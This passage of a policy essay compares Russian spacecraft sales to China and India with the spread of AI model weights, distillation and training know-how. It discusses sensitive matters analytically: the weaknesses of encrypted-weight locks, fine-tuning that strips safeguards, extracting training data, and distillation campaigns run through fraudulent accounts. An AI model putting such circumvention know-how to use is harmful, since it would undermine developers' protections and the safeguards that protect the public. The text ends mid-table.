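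The refusal does not account for all twenty years. India also had to build liquid-hydrogen plants and engine test stands, and Deccan Chronicle's *How scandal, curbs hit cryogenic engine project* attributes part of the delay to the jailing of the project's director. Even the pessimists at ISRO had expected the work to take about ten years without the promised technology. The rest therefore came from problems they had not foreseen, though having Russian engineers on hand might have prevented some.

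The purchase itself may also have delayed India. ISRO had been developing its own engine, with a simpler way of driving the fuel pumps, but dropped it when it signed the Russian contract. It then spent years learning to build a more complicated design. For its next, larger engine, ISRO returned to the simpler arrangement but kept the Russian way of making the combustion chamber. Buying a sample can thus lead a buyer to adopt the seller's design even when another would have been easier to develop.

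The refusal was also only partial. Russia still sold India special materials and equipment for fuelling the rocket at the launch site, and it tested the stage with Indian control electronics in Russia. India flew six of the Russian stages, and although four of those launches failed, the failures gave its engineers data that helped with the Indian version. Russia did withhold instruction in how to make the engine, and India had to replace that with years of its own testing.

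The refusal held because outsiders could hurt Russia and few other countries were willing to make the sale instead. Russia wanted access to American markets, and according to the State Department, all the regime's members had agreed that the sale broke its guidelines. Without this pressure, Russia would apparently have gone ahead. There is no record of comparable pressure in China's case, and the Sokol sale reportedly took place a month before the sanctions on Glavkosmos.

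India took longer with its engine than China did with most of its Soyuz purchases, but this doesn't show that refusing know-how always works better than selling samples. A cryogenic engine is harder to build than a pressure suit, and India's space programme had different funding and priorities. The refusal caused a long delay, but by the time the engine made its first operational flight in 2016, the United States had stopped objecting. It had welcomed India into the missile regime about two months earlier.

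### Does exclusion drive independent programmes?

Critics often argue that refusals push the excluded country to build its own technology. Their usual example is the Wolf Amendment, a 2011 American law that bars NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China. It allows exceptions if the agency certifies that no sensitive technology will leak, and it doesn't cover meetings that include other countries. Congress has kept the law in force and now also requires the FBI to review each certification.

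Responsible Statecraft's *Can the US start cooperating with China — in space?* (2021) makes the strongest version of the claim, saying that China is building its own space station "due almost entirely to the United States". CSIS, a Washington research institute, published a similar argument that counts Tiangong-1, the small laboratory that Shenzhou 8 docked with, as part of China's response to its exclusion from the International Space Station. But Tiangong-1 launched in 2011, the year of the amendment, so most of the work on it must have come earlier.

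China had planned a space station even earlier, as the third stage of the crewed programme its leadership approved on 21 September 1992. *Should the Wolf Amendment Be Repealed?* (Hart, Cheng and Weeden, 2025) presents both sides of the dispute, and Dean Cheng, who wants to keep the law, relies on this date. Hung (2022), in *Did Exclusion Ignite China's Drive to Compete in Space Station Technology?*, wants to end the exclusion but agrees with Cheng about the history, finding that the amendment neither started nor stopped China's station.

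Being shut out may still have affected the budget, timetable or size of China's space station, even if it was not the reason for building one. China had shown interest in the International Space Station before 2011. A vice minister said in October 2007 that China would like to take part, and China chose a docking system that it said would fit the station. Physics Today's *Ban on US–China space program ties means missed opportunities for NASA* also reports an earlier American rebuff. Dan Hart, a former space executive who wrote the case for repeal in the 2025 debate, argues that exclusion strengthened China's resolve. Nobody has published evidence from inside the Chinese programme that would settle the question.

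India gives the argument better support. Frontline says that doubts about the Russian deal revived India's own engine work, and India started the project to reproduce the Russian stage directly because it had lost the technology transfer. But ISRO was already trying to develop a cryogenic engine before the deal, and the transfer was also supposed to end with India making its own engines. Exclusion changed how India reached that goal, and probably when.

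The amendment also shows how hard it is to stop knowledge moving through research. In May 2026 the House Select Committee on China announced in *Select Committee Releases Report on NASA's Research Security* (2026) that it had found hundreds of NASA-supported publications with Chinese co-authors that may have broken the law. The committee supports the amendment and identified only possible violations, so the true number could be much lower.

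Exclusion also makes spaceflight less safe. In November 2025 a suspected debris strike damaged a window on Shenzhou-20 while it was at the Chinese station. Its crew came home in the next crew's spacecraft, and China sent up an empty Shenzhou. The Space Review's *Revisiting the Wolf Amendment after 15 years* explains that an American rescue was never likely because the two countries' spacecraft had different docking mechanisms, and any joint solution would have raised concerns about technology transfer and needed talks between governments.

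### The seller's position thirty years later

Russia lost much of its bargaining power over China well before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. *China's Energy and Security Relations with Russia* (2011), from the Stockholm institute SIPRI, found that China had placed no significant order for Russian arms since 2005. It also said Chinese people knew that Russians had long looked down on China and that they found it demeaning to become its junior supplier of raw materials. *Unequal partners* (2025), from the Swedish research centre SCEEUS, describes a power shift that now extends to defence and expresses doubt that Russia can get much more out of China.

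Russia now plans to buy Chinese machinery to build its rockets. The Insider's *Chinese entities supplying Russia with space militarization equipment* (2026) reports on internal documents from the Khrunichev centre, which makes the Angara rocket. The centre is moving production to Omsk and wants to raise output of the smaller version, which launches only military satellites, from one rocket a year to four. Of the 541 pieces of equipment in the plan, 57 are Chinese. These account for 24.3% of the equipment budget, about $11 million, but 91.5% of spending on what the analysts call the technological core.

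The second percentage calls for caution because it comes from Dallas Analytics, a company in Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, and depends on which machines the analysts counted as core. The documents describe planned purchases, so they don't prove that every machine has arrived. The forging presses and machining centres are also general factory equipment, not Soyuz technology returning to Russia.

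The reversal can't be blamed on the sales of the 1990s. In 2003, Oberg put China's national output and government budget at five times Russia's, so Russia would probably have become the weaker partner even if Zvezda had never sold China a spacesuit. The income from the sales may have been worth more to struggling Russian companies than secrecy, since China was making progress without them.

China's present leverage over Angara is also limited. Dallas Analytics points out that most of the machines are standard, so Russia could buy identical ones from another Chinese manufacturer if sanctions stopped the first. Individual suppliers therefore have little leverage over Russia, though the Chinese government would have a lot if it restricted them all.

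## What can a recipient do once it holds a model's weights?

A recipient with readable weights, the code to run them and a suitable server can use the model the same day, copy it freely and retrain it for new purposes, though a single server will not support many users. It does not get the data or methods used to make the model, or the developer's next model. Lacking the next model matters more than it did with spacecraft because AI developers replace their models so quickly. Some sellers install models on a customer's premises in a form the customer cannot read, which lets the customer use the model but do little else with it.

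### How weights change hands

The simplest route to a model's weights is open release. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, China has embraced open-weight models, and researchers say this is helping it close the AI capability gap with the United States. American companies also release models openly. Mitchell (2026), in *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies*, describes a service that runs NVIDIA's open Nemotron models for US government agencies on air-gapped computers, which have no connection to unsecured networks. The agencies can train the models on their own data, and they own the resulting weights.

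A developer can instead license its models to a partner that runs them, as OpenAI has done with Microsoft in the best-documented case. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) announced in October, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. It also had rights to OpenAI's research, defined as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems", but only until 2030. Those rights would end sooner if an expert panel verified that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities.

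Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that a model's weights, its architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning it do not count as research. Microsoft therefore keeps its rights to these after its research rights end. But models that OpenAI intends only for research or internal use do count as research, so Microsoft could lose access to OpenAI's strongest unreleased models while still selling the released ones.

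Microsoft (2026) announced amended terms on 27 April. Its licence to models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI can license them to others. The announcement doesn't mention research methods, but an amendment normally leaves other terms in place, so the 2030 limit probably still applies. The licence is a poor guide to what a rival company or a foreign state could buy, because Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI when the two signed the October agreement.

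Google puts its Gemini models inside customers' own buildings. *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) describes two versions. The connected version runs on the customer's hardware, and Google manages the software remotely. The air-gapped version runs on hardware that Google supplies and has no outside connection.

Under the April 2026 wording of the contract for the air-gapped version, Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms*, the main generative models "are not licensed to Customer". Google operates them, and the customer may send them requests but may not download any part of them, reverse-engineer them or use their answers to build similar models. When its order ends, a government must delete any models it has received.

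Under Google's terms, the customer controls its data and its building, but Google controls the model. This suggests that customers must still accept less capable models to keep control, although Cirrascale, a smaller cloud company that offers Gemini in both versions, advertises that they no longer have to. A customer that wants to own its weights still needs an open model, and Google's air-gapped platform now supports some of those too.

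The connected version protects the weights with a technical lock as well as a contract. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes this kind of lock. The developer encrypts the weights and sets the conditions for releasing the key. The customer's server then starts a confidential virtual machine, a sealed part of the computer whose memory even the server's administrators cannot normally read. The server sends evidence of what software is running inside (remote attestation). If the evidence matches what the developer approved, a separate service releases the key, and the weights become readable only inside the sealed machine and the protected memory of its AI chips. The customer can send in questions and receive answers without seeing the weights. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* presents this as protection for the customer's prompts too.

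The attestation must continue as long as the model runs. Google Cloud requires a constant internet connection, and if the server loses contact for more than 30 minutes, the sealed machines shut down until contact resumes. Google can therefore stop a model on a customer's premises, which Zvezda could not do with its suit in Beijing.

NVIDIA acknowledges that the lock does not protect against flaws in the code that runs the model, a corrupt or hacked administrator of the key service, or physical attack. It also doesn't stop side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing or power use. A company that could lose its contract has good reason not to attack its own server, but a state with the server in its own building, skilled engineers and plenty of time might well try. The air-gapped version can't rely on regular contact with Google, so its protection has to come from the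 hardware, the people who operate it and the contract.

An owner whose weights are stolen has no contract to enforce against the thief and, if the stolen weights are readable, no technical lock either. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, somebody posted them on a file-sharing network. Once copies were circulating, the leak had much the same effect as an open release, though without Meta's permission.

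No transfer of frontier-model weights from one government to another is publicly known. The best-known delivery of weights to a government was from OpenAI to its own, the United States. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* set out a plan to work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that August that OpenAI's o3 was running there on a classified network, for researchers at three nuclear-weapons laboratories. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026) recounts how the weights got there. In a passage reproduced in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, an OpenAI representative arrives with armed security and locked metal briefcases.

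American companies also supply foreign governments. SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists three Singaporean government bodies among the early users of Gemini on their own premises. This is a commercial sale, as Energia's sale of the Soyuz capsule to China reportedly was.

### A worked example: one trillion parameters

A model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), stored at one byte each, would take up one terabyte and fit on an ordinary disk drive. Sending it over a line that carries 10 gigabits a second would take about 13 minutes. At 1 gigabit a second, it would take about two and a quarter hours. Real transfers are usually somewhat slower because lines rarely run at full speed.

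For the model to answer quickly, its weights need to be in the memory of AI accelerators, the specialised chips that do most of the computing. Eight accelerators with 141 gigabytes each provide 1,128 gigabytes, enough for the weights with 128 gigabytes to spare. Servers with this much memory are sold commercially. The one Google certifies for connected Gemini is a Dell machine with eight NVIDIA H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes each. Google has not published Gemini's size, and it can't be inferred from the server's memory.

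The same model would need two of these servers if each parameter took up two bytes, but would fit on four chips at half a byte per parameter, which usually reduces its quality somewhat.

The spare memory limits how many people can use the model at once, because the server stores intermediate results for every conversation. If a long conversation takes two gigabytes, the server can hold at most 64 of them, before allowing for other software. A service with 100,000 such conversations at once would need more than 1,500 servers, with about 12,500 chips in total. The two-gigabyte figure is only illustrative, since memory use per conversation differs a lot between models.

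One server might be enough for a research group or a team of hackers, but it could not support a national AI service. A recipient with a supercomputer can do much more. The supercomputer Venado, for example, has 2,560 modules that each combine an ordinary processor with an AI accelerator.

Fine-tuning the whole model takes more memory than running it, because the training software also stores information about how each parameter should change. A common method uses about 16 bytes per parameter, or 16 terabytes for this model, which would take at least 114 of the same chips, in 15 servers. Another method uses less memory by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small add-on called an adapter. An adapter with a billion parameters, a thousandth of the model's size, needs about 16 gigabytes. That could fit in the spare memory of one server, although training also needs some working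 space.

Fine-tuning can adapt a model to a new language or specialist task, and it can also remove safeguards. Anyone who holds readable weights can do this without permission. Google's contract for air-gapped customers treats adapters and fine-tuned models differently. Google does not claim ownership of an adapter that a customer makes with its own data, except for any Google technology in it, but it owns the rights to a fine-tuned version of a Google model, which only the customer may use.

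None of this would let the recipient train a comparable model from scratch. Even if it knew exactly how, it would need thousands of times as many chips as one server holds.

### What the weights reveal

The files reveal much of the model's architecture, since the arrays of weights show how many layers it has and how wide they are. The recipient can also study how the model works by changing parts of it and seeing how its answers change.

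A recipient may also be able to recover some of the training data. Models memorise parts of their training text, and a holder with unlimited access can keep trying prompts until the model repeats some of it. Google forbids its customers to use prompts to discover training data, which suggests it thinks they might succeed. But the recovered passages would not reveal training know-how, such as the proportions in which the developer mixed its sources.

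A recipient can copy a model without knowing which training choices made it work, because a copied file is exact. Many of those choices may have been lucky, like the short wire in the lasers Harry Collins studied, but the copy keeps the benefit of all of them. The recipient needs to know which choices mattered only when it tries to train a better model.

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft supports this distinction. Ending Microsoft's rights to the research before its rights to the models would mean little if Microsoft could work out OpenAI's methods from the weights. The evidence isn't decisive, because OpenAI may mainly have wanted to protect its unreleased models, which also count as research.

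Weights reveal little about how their makers trained the model, but they can help the recipient work out its own methods for training the next one, which a capsule can't do. A strong model can write code, suggest experiments and produce training examples for another model (a form of distillation). A recipient that holds the weights can do all of this without a provider noticing or limiting its requests.

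The objects China bought from Russia worked quite differently.

| | Does it work on delivery? | What can the recipient study? | How hard is it to make another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stripped Soyuz capsule | No | Shape and structure | Needs a factory and the missing systems |
| Sokol cabin suit | Yes | The complete suit | Needed its own materials, manufacturing and tests |
| Encrypted weights | Yes, while the seller allows it | Only the model's answers | Copies are useless without the key |
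| Readable weights | Yes, with a suitable server | Architecture and behaviour, but not the training process | A copy takes minutes |

China could study the stripped capsule but not fly it, whereas a customer with encrypted weights can use the model but not study it. A buyer that wants to build its own technology may therefore learn more from something like the capsule. The encrypted model is better for a buyer that only wants the work done, provided it accepts that the seller can shut the model down.

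Russia had similar power over the Su-27 while China needed Russian engines. Good encryption is harder to bypass than a jet engine is to replace, but a customer can avoid the seller altogether by downloading an open model. The seller's leverage therefore depends on how much better its model is than the open ones.

### How quickly do weights lose value?

Spacecraft designs can stay useful for decades. Institute 507 could spend years on its version of the Sokol suit, which was already an old design, because the needs of an astronaut in a leaking cabin had hardly changed. If a recipient spent that long studying an AI model from 2026, the model would probably be obsolete by the end.

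Google's schedule shows how quickly models are replaced. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, Google released the model on 19 May 2026 and may retire it from its main AI platform as early as 19 May 2027. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud*, reported on 30 October that the model was generally available on air-gapped hardware, more than five months into that guaranteed year. In June 2026, Google's documentation for the connected version still listed only the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, although Google had announced in April a preview of newer models for some hardware.

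The delay at Los Alamos was similar. OpenAI delivered o3 in May 2025, and the laboratory announced in late August that the model was running. OpenAI had released GPT-5, its next flagship model, three weeks before that announcement.

Retirement dates overstate how much value a model loses for someone who has its weights. Google may stop serving a model that is still useful because a newer one is cheaper to run. A recipient with readable weights can keep using the model after that date for as long as it has working chips. It is also safe from interruptions like the June 2026 interruption to foreign use of Anthropic's models, which *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) discusses.

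Stolen weights are more valuable to a competitor the further they are ahead of any model it could download. The competitor's head start lasts until an equally capable open model appears. Suppose, for example, that this happens nine months after a closed model is finished. A competitor that steals the weights as soon as the model is finished, before the developer has released it, has a head start of nine months, while one that steals them three months later has six. If open models are catching up, as the researchers cited by CBS News suggest, the head start is shrinking.

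A model's age matters much less to someone who wants it for a particular task. A model that can translate intercepted messages in 2026 will still be able to in 2030. Models also stay useful for harmful tasks, except where defences improve. A model's ability to break into software becomes less useful as people fix the flaws it can find, but any instructions it can give for making a poison would stay dangerous for much longer. A model can therefore lose most of its commercial value and remain nearly as dangerous as it was at release.

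Microsoft's position is better than a thief's because its licence covers OpenAI's models through 2032, including those OpenAI has yet to make. A thief has only the model it took, so to stay near the frontier it would have to keep stealing, switch to open models as they improve, or learn to train its own.

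## How does training know-how spread without the weights?

Training know-how spreads through published research, open releases, engineers who change jobs, distillation and independent rediscovery. These routes have let other developers stay only months behind the leading AI companies, while China needed years to turn most of its Russian purchases into working systems. The need for tacit knowledge slows copying less in AI than it did in spacecraft. The need for computing power is a stronger barrier, but it mostly protects the newest capabilities, because last year's get cheaper to reproduce.

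### Publication and open releases

The transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, became public in a 2017 paper by Google researchers. Distillation also came out of published research. Helen Toner, who leads a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, traces it to a 2015 Google paper on image and speech recognition (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026).

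Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much a developer could gain from public work alone. They trained small models on combinations of published training recipes and public bodies of text, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, newer data cut the computing needed for a given test score by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If these gains multiply, public work made training about 44 times more efficient in six years, or a little under twice as efficient each year. However, the runs used at most 10<sup>19</sup> operations, millions of times fewer than a frontier run, so the figures could be quite different at full scale.

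Leading companies now publish much less about their methods. METR, an organisation that assesses AI risks, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

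Companies have recently been more open about their results. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published several years of figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after pre-training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that laboratories rarely share such data. A rival can learn from these figures how fast the leaders are improving, but not what methods they use.

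Most Chinese developers publish their models' weights and source code. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Code and technical reports supply some of what the weights don't, such as how the developers arranged the stages of training. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes prominent US developers building products on Chinese open models. Building on a model doesn't teach them to train one, but their engineers can read the Chinese reports as easily as engineers in China can.

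### People who change jobs

Staff at AI companies know a lot that the companies don't publish. Toner uses the term "algorithmic secrets" for private insights into designing and training models, such as the sequence of training steps and practical know-how. Many of these secrets would fit in a few sentences, and Toner says researchers often carry them in their heads to new employers, including some in other countries.

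A group that included several of the people behind GPT-3 left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company released the first Claude model two years later. The laboratories in Harry Collins's laser study needed contact with somebody who had already built a working laser. An AI company with enough money can get the equivalent contact by hiring someone who has already built a working model, or most of a team that has.

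Thieves can get the same knowledge without hiring anyone, and Toner describes three cases. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information on how it develops its technology. In January 2026 a US court found Linwei Ding guilty of taking large amounts of confidential information from Google, much of it about AI chips. That April, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. If Patel and Han's results hold at larger scale, the Mercor data could be more useful to a rival than a stolen training recipe.

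### How distillation works

A developer that wants to distil a stronger model starts by choosing a skill, such as repairing faulty code, and collecting thousands of tasks that require it. It sends the tasks to the stronger model, known as the teacher, and saves the answers. It checks the answers, for example by running the repaired code, and discards the bad ones. Then it trains its own model, the student, on the rest. If tests show that the student is still weak at something, the developer sends the teacher more tasks of that kind.

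In the training step, the student learns to predict the teacher's answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 10%. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here about 2.3. The training algorithm adjusts the student's weights to make the token more likely, and if the probability rises to 50%, the error falls to about 0.7. Over millions of tokens, the student learns to answer more like the teacher.

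In the original version of the method, the student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to all possible answers, which contain more information than the teacher's final answer alone. Hosted services usually return only text, so outsiders mostly have to train their models on the finished answers.

Even a small set of one model's answers can be useful for training another. A Reuters investigation, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

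Distillation is more like learning from a sample than receiving a blueprint. The student's developers can see what a good answer looks like, but they do not see the teacher's training data, rewards or failed runs. Chinese engineers were in a similar position when they took the Sokol suit apart without Russian drawings. Toner makes the related point that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training but cannot take a whole model.

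A hosted model offers much more to copy than a spacesuit does, though. Its user can ask for new answers on any subject, millions of times, and can also have it grade the student model's work, which is closer to hiring an instructor. Some distillers ask the teacher model to write out the reasoning behind an answer it has already given. This may show the student how to work through a problem, but it doesn't show the developers how to train a model like the teacher.

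### How much distillation has taken place?

The most detailed count comes from Anthropic, whose model was a target. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers, and one reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. MiniMax accounted for about 80% of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 1%.

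Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. China's spacesuit designers, by contrast, had to wait twelve years between their first Russian Sokol suit and their first Orlan.

Anthropic can count exchanges on its own servers, so its totals are probably accurate. Its claims about who was behind them depend on account data that outsiders can't check. Anthropic also supports restrictions on chip sales to China and uses the campaigns to argue for them.

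On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese AI companies of targeting American models in a joint advisory. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists the models each one targeted.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count in February 2026 | What the US agencies alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
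| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Organised campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Extraction of reasoning and reinforcement-learning data |
| Alibaba | Not included | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve Qwen |
| StepFun | Not included | Extraction of reasoning and coding skills in late 2025 and early 2026 |
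| Z.AI | Not included | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The agencies thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns but did not say it directed them. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

Distillation in China goes well beyond these six. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. For example, researchers at the food-delivery company Meituan worked with a university to train a small model on plans that GPT-4o had written for coordinating AI agents. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* draws on dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 and reports that the military and public security services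 use models built partly by distillation.

These amounts are small compared with what pre-training requires. Toner describes training datasets of several trillion words, while the agencies accuse Z.AI of taking billions of tokens, roughly a thousandth as much. No developer could train a large model from scratch on that. But post-training uses far less data, so a few billion well-chosen tokens could improve a model significantly at that stage.

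### Does distillation explain China's progress?

The US agencies wrote that distillation campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy, as quoted by CyberScoop. According to ExecutiveGov, they also said the campaigns had narrowed the performance gap and reduced what the companies spent on research and computing. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed.

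Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, telling Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner had testified in April that distillation was unlikely to be the only factor "or even primary", and that public information did not show how much it contributed. Toner also warned against basing policy on the assumption that Chinese advances come only from theft, because China's AI scientists are "genuinely innovative".

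A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the teacher's answers and compare the results, but nobody has published one for a leading Chinese model. The small volume of text supports Toner's view, because the Chinese companies must have built capable base models mostly by other means. The agencies have a stronger case on particular skills. Anthropic says all three campaigns targeted reasoning in agents, tool use and coding, which developers teach largely in post-training and which customers will pay for.

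Better enforcement could provide some evidence of how much distillation matters. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argues that the abilities of distilled models may not last as companies get better at detecting the practice. If American companies shut most distillers out and Chinese models kept pace anyway, distillation would look much less important. The Shanghai researchers who used o1's answers similarly cautioned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

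Chinese officials defend distillation as a standard technique. A US official told Reuters that, at talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials said they were open to acting when distillation amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. China's embassy in Washington called the September advisory a deliberate attack on the country's AI development.

The Chinese officials are right about the technique. Google distils its large Gemini models into its smaller Flash models, and academics distil commercial models for research. The US government accepts some distillation too. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes an official who objected specifically to "large-scale, covert industrial distillation". The disagreement is therefore mostly about permission and purpose. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing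 systems.

### A fast reproduction: o1 and R1

DeepSeek's R1 is the best-known case of fast reproduction. In September 2024 OpenAI released preview versions of o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI described the training method only in outline and hid the model's full reasoning from users. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which got similar scores on mathematics and coding tests, and published the model's weights and an account of how it was trained.

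R1 appeared just over four months after the o1 previews and about five weeks after the full version of o1, as dated by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. China's shortest hardware lag after a purchase was four and a half years, for the spacewalk suit. However, OpenAI had worked on the method before announcing it, so the lag from discovery to reproduction was longer than four months.

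Some of the speed may have come from distillation. Just Security, a law and policy journal, says Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's service in 2024. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek has denied deliberately training R1 on their output.

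But DeepSeek's published method does not need a teacher model for its central step. The model is rewarded for correctly solving problems whose answers a program can check, such as math exercises. Over many attempts, it learns to write longer reasoning and correct its own mistakes. Other researchers reproduced parts of this on small models within weeks of publication. OpenAI's announcement probably also helped DeepSeek by showing that training a model to reason was worth the expense. R1 was therefore probably at least partly an independent rediscovery, even if OpenAI's answers also helped.

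### How far behind are open-weight models?

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are still some months behind the best closed models on the market.

The delay is longer if we count models that companies have not released. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology publication, points out three internal models on Anthropic's newly published charts, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released. Rivals need access to a model to distil it, so keeping a model internal protects it from this route for a while.

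The same delay also means a larger gap in ability when the leaders are improving faster. Since September 2024 the best score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, so a three-month delay would equal about 3.5 points. The leaders may have sped up recently. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. This is one company's result on a test set drawn from its own code, so it doesn't mean that models are improving seven times faster overall. But if the frontier has accelerated, followers have to improve faster to stay the same number of months behind.

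### Does tacit knowledge protect AI?

Experience of very large training runs is scarce because only a few companies can afford them, and a mistake can waste weeks on thousands of chips. Small experiments don't fully prepare a team, because some methods work much better at large scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a change to a model's design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run but four times as efficient in one 100,000 times larger. A team that could afford only the small run might drop the idea. Some problems, like those with Shenzhou's parachutes, also show up only in full-scale tests.

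But many of the secrets Toner describes are not tacit. One that fits in a sentence can leak in a single message, unlike a skill that takes years of practice. AI companies depend more on secrecy than spacecraft makers did, and secrets are hard to keep when so many of the people who know them can change jobs.

AI developers also learn from their mistakes faster than spacecraft builders do. China made four uncrewed Shenzhou flights in a little over three years, and each could reveal only a few faults. In that time, an AI developer can train hundreds of small models and often see within hours whether a change has helped. These small runs let a team start its first large run with far fewer untested ideas, though they don't replace experience of large runs.

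AI agents now do some of the research too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed tasks from the company's researchers without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that serves a model to users.

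The 79% figure matters most here because monitoring a large run is part of the experience newcomers lack. A company with a capable agent may need fewer veterans, and it can download an open-weight model to use as that agent.

OpenAI's numbers are limited evidence of know-how. They are estimates, and they cover tasks that researchers chose to hand over, which probably excludes many they thought an agent would fail. Spotting a fault in a training run is also easier than deciding whether to stop it. The effect on overall progress may be modest too. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, guesses that AI made engineering about 1.6 times as fast at the leading companies but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, partly because experiments also need computing power.

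### Is computing power the main barrier?

A developer that knows how to train a frontier model still needs the chips. According to 机器之心, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. An NVIDIA H100 chip can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a large run might use 40% of that. At that rate, 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take about 29,000 chips 100 days.

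McCandlish added that people often overestimate the computing behind Anthropic's models, so this is a lower barrier than many people assumed. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. If so, both know-how and a leak of it are worth more than those estimates implied.

The barrier to reaching any fixed level of ability also falls over time. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues combined scores from many tests on one scale and estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. An earlier study by Ho and others, which covered pre-training from 2012 to 2023, had found about threefold. MIRI, a research institute that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, estimated a 16-fold to 60-fold yearly improvement between 2023 and 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*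 (2025), based on how quickly later models matched earlier ones with less computing.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of the MIRI post objected that a few wasteful models, such as Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, account for most of the difference. Their developers had apparently used a lot of computing power to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with much less. This matters for forecasts because a follower would save less computing power when matching an efficient model than a wasteful one.

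The table applies each rate to the run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and shows how many H100 chips a follower would need to match the model in 100 days.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Chips needed one year later | Chips needed two years later |
|---|---|---|
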